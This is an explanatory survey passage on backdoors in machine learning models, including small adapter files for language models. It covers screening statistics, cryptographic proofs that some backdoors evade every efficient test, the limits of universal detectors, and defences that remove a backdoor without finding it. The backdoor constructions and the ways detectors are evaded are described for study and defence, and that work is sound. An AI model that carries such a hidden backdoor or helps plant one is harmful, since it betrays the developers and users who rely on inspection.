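If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a thickness of 16, $U$ and $V$ together contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many. Adapters therefore take little computation to train and are easy to share, and an attacker can distribute a backdoor in a small file that works with a widely trusted model.

The same design helps the inspector, because the adapter contains the whole difference between the supplier's version and the original. The inspector doesn't need to subtract one set of weights from the other. They can get the original model from its official source and compare its behaviour with and without the adapter. As with any fine-tuned model, a difference alone isn't suspicious.

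Screening in two stages makes sense when backdoors are rare. In the example of 10,000 models, the first scan flagged 10 backdoored models and 211 clean ones. Suppose a slower second test caught 90% of those backdoored models and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. About nine backdoored and 11 clean models would remain, few enough for people to investigate by hand. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. If both respond to the same natural backdoor, the second will repeat the first one's false alarm.

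CrowdStrike sells security products, so its description of its own method is weaker evidence than an independent test. A company considering such a service should ask how many clean adapters the vendor has scanned and how many it wrongly flagged. It should also ask whether the test included adapters from outside the vendor, since those the vendor trains itself may all be trained the same way.

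## Mathematical proofs about detection and removal

The experiments and scans so far do not settle whether a better detector could find every backdoor. Some of the theorems below concern backdoors that no practical test can detect. Others show that a developer can sometimes remove a backdoor without ever detecting it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make the classifier approve any application by changing the application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

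Let $h$ be a classifier from honest training and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $T$, the difference

$$\big|\Pr[T \text{ flags } \tilde h]-\Pr[T \text{ flags } h]\big|$$

is negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The first probability is the test's true positive rate and the second is its false positive rate. A test that caught 60% of these backdoors would therefore also flag about 60% of clean models, which makes it useless.

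The broader of the paper's two main theorems applies to inspectors who have only query access. If one-way functions exist, an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that these inspectors can't detect. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all modern cryptography depends on them. In the proof, every working trigger contains a valid digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding a trigger would mean forging a signature, so an inspector can't find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, and seeing other triggered inputs doesn't help.

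So a query-based search, such as DeBackdoor's, can never rule out every backdoor. An inspector with the weights couldn't construct a trigger either, but might be able to detect the backdoor without one. The network has to contain a part that checks signatures, and the construction in the proof isn't designed to hide that part.

The theorem for inspectors who can examine all the weights and the training data is much narrower. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of random, fixed weights, where only the output layer is trained. The attacker draws the "random" weights from a distribution with a hidden regularity that can be found only with the key. Anyone who could efficiently tell these weights from truly random ones could also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which the proof assumes are hard. Encryption designed to withstand quantum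 computers relies on the same kind of problem.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that this second result has a weakness, because someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable, but it gives its owner no special power over the network, which was already easy to fool.

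The bank can also defend itself without detecting a backdoor. Since the attacker tampers only with the random numbers, the bank could supply its own and demand a cryptographic proof that the company used them in the agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) caution that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This defence also suits a company that rents out computers better than one that sells its expertise.

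Fine-tuning isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor. The same paper proves that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the usual method of training. A developer would probably notice that the weights weren't changing, though, and that would be a good reason to reject the network.

### Proofs for deeper and pre-trained networks

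Three later papers extend the result for visible weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers networks in general, but only if the supplier's honest procedure ends by obfuscating the network. Obfuscation here means rewriting a program so that nobody can efficiently tell it from another obfuscated program with the same behaviour. The proof assumes that one-way functions and this kind of obfuscation exist. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the known obfuscation methods are far from practical. An ordinary file of weights is not obfuscated in this sense, so the theorem has little bearing on the models developers download today.

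Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, come closer to those models. Their theorem covers pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether a set of random vectors comes from

$$\mathcal N(0,I)\quad\text{or}\quad \mathcal N(0,\,I+\theta vv^{\top}),$$

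where $v$ is an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. In the second case the vectors vary slightly more along $v$, but finding such a direction among all the possible ones is believed to be infeasible when $\theta$ is small. The proof shows that an efficient detector for the backdoor would also solve this problem.

Nobody can write down the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces, so it is difficult to choose what to compare the backdoored model with. Choudhary and colleagues use a clean classifier with random noise added to its weights, too little to change any of its answers. They argue that a sound detector has to pass these noisy models because they behave exactly like the clean one. This is true of a detector that must judge behaviour alone, but an inspector could examine the weights and reject any model with unexplained noise in them. That would cause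 few false alarms if honest suppliers rarely add such noise. Comparing the file with a trustworthy original would also reveal the change.

The experiments also fit the theorem imperfectly. Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN did little better than guessing, with an average difference of 0.12 between their true and false positive rates. But the backdoor lowered accuracy by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points. If the noisy reference gives the same answers as the original, an inspector who knew the original's accuracy could sometimes detect the backdoor just by measuring accuracy. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it describes what happens as the layers become extremely wide.

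Bogdanov and colleagues' own theorem also covers inspectors with unlimited computing power. It has three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed table of random numbers that compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ values.
- The remaining layers never stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the colour values of pixels.

The backdoor's key is a pattern that its owner can add to any input, clearly changing the input but barely changing the network's output. The backdoor has no target class. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody without the key can efficiently find any two clearly different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. This avoids the weakness of the 2022 result.

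The proof counts how many possible keys would fit a given table of random numbers. This count is almost the same for nearly every table, so choosing the key first and then a table to fit it barely changes the distribution of tables. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, any test's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the number of values. With 10,000 inputs and 100 values, that is about 0.1. An inspector of such a network could ask the supplier to take the first layer from a public source of random numbers, but the theorem does not cover most downloaded networks because their first layer is trained.

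### Why no detector works for every backdoor

A different question is whether a single detector could work against every possible attack. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat detection as a statistical test. A fair coin decides whether a model's $N$ training examples all come from a clean distribution $P_0$, or whether a share $\rho$ of them comes from the attacker's distribution $P_b$. The detector receives the trained model and some extra clean examples, and has to guess how the coin fell. Its error is

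$$R=\tfrac12\,(\text{false positive rate}+\text{false negative rate}),$$

so random guessing gives 0.5. A universal detector would have to keep $R$ below some limit $\alpha$ for every pair of distributions that differ by at least a set amount, $1-\beta$.

If there are infinitely many possible examples, no detector can guarantee an error below 0.5, even if it sees the training set and knows the clean distribution exactly. In the proof, the attacker secretly draws a long list of examples from the clean distribution and takes all the poisoned examples from that list. Each one looks ordinary. Only repeated examples could reveal the attack, and they are unlikely if the list is much longer than the square of the training set's size. The same reasoning explains why it takes 23 people for an even chance that two share a birthday, though there are 365 possible days.

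When the number of possible examples is finite, the proof gives a minimum size for the training set. Pichler and colleagues calculate that, for an error of 10% and $\beta=0.001$, CIFAR-10 would need at least $10^{3697}$ training images, but it has 50,000. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is about ten.

These figures make detection look more hopeless than it is. They are based on every possible grid of coloured pixels, and the proof spreads the clean data evenly over all of them, so nearly every "clean image" is random static. The attacker's secret list also contains only ordinary examples with ordinary labels, and training on it needn't plant any harmful behaviour. The theorem rules out only detectors that assume nothing about the data or the attack.

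The paper also gives a small, more realistic example. A detector projects the training data onto one direction and checks whether the results follow the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the direction relabels and shifts about half of 150 examples in a way that preserves this distribution. This moves the classifier's decision boundary without triggering the detector.

Detection is possible when there are few possible examples and plenty of data. The detector then counts how often each example occurs and compares the counts with $P_0$. If $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of possible examples, a detector with an error of at most $\alpha$ exists whenever

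$$\alpha > 2|\mathcal X|\exp\!\left(-\frac{2N\rho^2(1-\beta)^2}{|\mathcal X|^2}\right).$$

With ten possible examples, a tenth of the data poisoned and $\beta=0.5$, about 120,000 training examples are enough for an error of 5%. Detection is easier if the poisoned examples could never occur in clean data, because a single impossible example then reveals the poisoning. But these results assume a detector with access to the training set and the clean distribution, which someone inspecting a downloaded model usually lacks.

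### How detectors can still catch 99% of backdoors

The impossibility theorems show that undetectable backdoors exist, or that every detector fails against some attack. These results are compatible with high detection rates in experiments, which measure how often one detector succeeds against the attacks its developers chose. Suppose attackers upload 1,000 backdoored models, 990 made by ordinary data poisoning and ten with a cryptographic backdoor. A detector that catches 99% of the poisoned models, as HTell did in its main test, will find about 980 of them. It will flag the cryptographic backdoors only as often as it flags clean models, so at a false positive rate of 2% it will probably miss all ten and still detect about 98% of the backdoored models overall.

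Ordinary poisoning leaves traces, such as unusual weights in the last layer, because nothing in the training prevents them. The cryptographic proofs concern attackers who choose the weights so that no usable trace remains. A high detection rate is therefore good evidence that a method catches backdoors from careless attackers and those who use published methods, but weak evidence that it catches one a skilled attacker designed to pass inspection.

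Researchers can also prove that a detector works against a limited class of attacks. *CBD* (2023) gives a condition under which its detector is guaranteed to catch an attack, and an upper bound on the detector's false positive rate. The detector uses conformal prediction, a general method that sets a threshold from the scores of known clean examples. For instance, if a new clean model is drawn in the same way as 99 clean reference models, it has a one in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of them. The detection guarantee doesn't cover attacks that fail the condition, so it is compatible with the theorems above.

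### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an advantage that offline inspectors don't have: the defender sees the input that may contain the trigger. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$, which answers 0 or 1, from a known class of functions.
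2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$ but may differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to say which.

Detection depends on the random choice in the second step. If the attacker could choose everything after seeing the trigger, they could make the "original" and "backdoored" functions interchangeable, and the defender could only guess.

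With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. If the VC dimension is $d$, the best guaranteed chance is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender labels small samples of inputs with the function received, learns a new function from each sample, and lets the new functions vote on the suspicious input. Most samples miss the few inputs that the attacker changed, so the vote usually gives the original answer. If the received function disagrees with the vote, the defender reports a backdoor.

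The proof implies that for a VC dimension of $d=100$ and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the defender can win about 99.85% of the time. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, the same argument gives no guarantee. A large neural network has a very large VC dimension, so the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers. This voting method also takes exponential time.

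Christiano and colleagues prove that, for defenders with realistic computing power, every class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples is also efficiently defendable. They also prove that the class of all reasonably small logical circuits is not efficiently defendable, assuming that one-way functions and obfuscation exist. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for all networks, even when the input being checked contains the trigger.

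Defence is easier than learning for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, an answer that takes 20 questions to reach applies to about one input in a million. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must therefore involve an unusually long path in either the original or the backdoored tree. Long paths are rarely used in a small original tree, so the defender can count the questions and report a backdoor if there are too many. This takes no more time than running the tree once. The result suggests that inspectors may do better by studying how a model reached an answer than by training another model for comparison, though nobody has proved a similar result for ordinary neural networks.

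### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, start from an old method of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers on a clock face but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To add 3 and 5, a user can pick a random number $u$, ask for $3+u$ and $5-u$, then ask for the sum of the two answers. Each attempt takes three questions, so its result is wrong at most about 45% of the time, and the most common result over many attempts is almost certainly right. An attacker who had corrupted only the answer to "3 + 5" would gain nothing, because the user rarely asks that question.

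The researchers apply this idea to models that are accurate on average but may give malicious answers on chosen inputs. The developer can check the average accuracy with a few clean examples. The researchers make assumptions about the task, but not about how the attacker built the model. They prove that some assumption about the task is necessary, because no method can work for every distribution of data.

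The simplest case is a task whose correct answers lie close to a linear function of $n$ inputs spread evenly over a region without dents or holes. To get a safe answer for an input $x^*$, the program picks two other points on a straight line with $x^*$, chosen so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. If the model gives 30 at distance 4 from $x^*$ and 35 at distance 5, the line implies 10 at $x^*$. The program repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't grow with $n$. The method also needs no clean examples, whereas learning a new linear function takes at least about $n$ of them.

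The basic method loses precision. To guarantee an error of at most $\delta$, it needs an original model that is accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs, where $n$ is the number of input variables. For a house-price model with 100 input variables, guaranteeing an error of at most \$10,000 would require the original model to be within \$5 nearly everywhere. A second theorem reduces this loss if the errors in the correct labels are random and not malicious. For polynomials of degree $d$, the error can grow by a factor of the order of $(nd^2)^d$, which is 160,000 for 100 input variables and degree 2, before counting constants.

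Another theorem shows how to produce a whole clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. It applies when the inputs are independent yes-or-no values, with yes and no equally likely, and the correct answers are close to a combination of patterns that each have a noticeable weight. Small decision trees are an example. Any accurate model, even a backdoored one, must contain these patterns, so a program can find them by querying the suspect model. It then estimates their weights from the developer's own clean data. The resulting model is practically independent of which accurate model the attacker supplied. For some of these tasks, this method is more efficient than learning from scratch.

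The simpler method in the 2022 paper averages the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input. This removes the effect of any trigger that is small compared with the alterations. But an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can use a larger trigger, or corrupt the answers for all the inputs around a chosen one. The 2024 method avoids this weakness by querying the model on inputs from the whole distribution. These proofs give some theoretical support to TrojAI's later turn towards repair, but nobody has shown that recognising photographs or writing text satisfies their assumptions.

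### Projecting an agent's observations

In reinforcement learning, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, protect a backdoored agent by filtering what it observes. They assume that the trigger changes the observation in directions that ordinary observations hardly use. The developer runs the agent in a clean environment and finds the $d$ directions $u_1,\dots,u_d$ along which its observations vary most. From then on, the agent receives only the part of each observation $s$ that lies in these directions,

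$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}(u_i\cdot s)\,u_i .$$

For example, if clean observations always have the form $(a,b,0)$ and the trigger changes the last number to 5, the filter sets it back to 0. The developer doesn't need to know what the trigger is or whether there is one.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which uses the same approach for agents that manage mobile networks, gives the guarantee as

$$V^*-V \le \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i}\;+\;\epsilon .$$

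$V^*$ is the total reward of the best clean agent, and $V$ is that of the filtered agent under attack. $D$ is the number of values in an observation, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda_i$ is how much clean observations vary in direction $i$. $L$ limits how sharply the backdoored agent's behaviour can change with its observations. The square root measures the useful information the filter throws away, and $\epsilon$ is the error from estimating the directions with limited data.

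Bharti and colleagues show that the number of clean interactions needed grows in proportion to $D/\big((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2\big)$. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that number by 10,000. The bound in *ORAN-DEFEND* also grows when there is no clear gap between the directions kept and those discarded. Far less data may be enough in practice, since the agent in that paper's test recovered fully with eight clean episodes.

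The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover a trigger made of changes that also occur in normal play, and an attacker who expects the filter can choose such a trigger. The same filter removed the white square from Breakout but left the missing tile in the experiments by Vyas and colleagues. Because the developer doesn't know the trigger, they can't directly check whether the guarantee applies.
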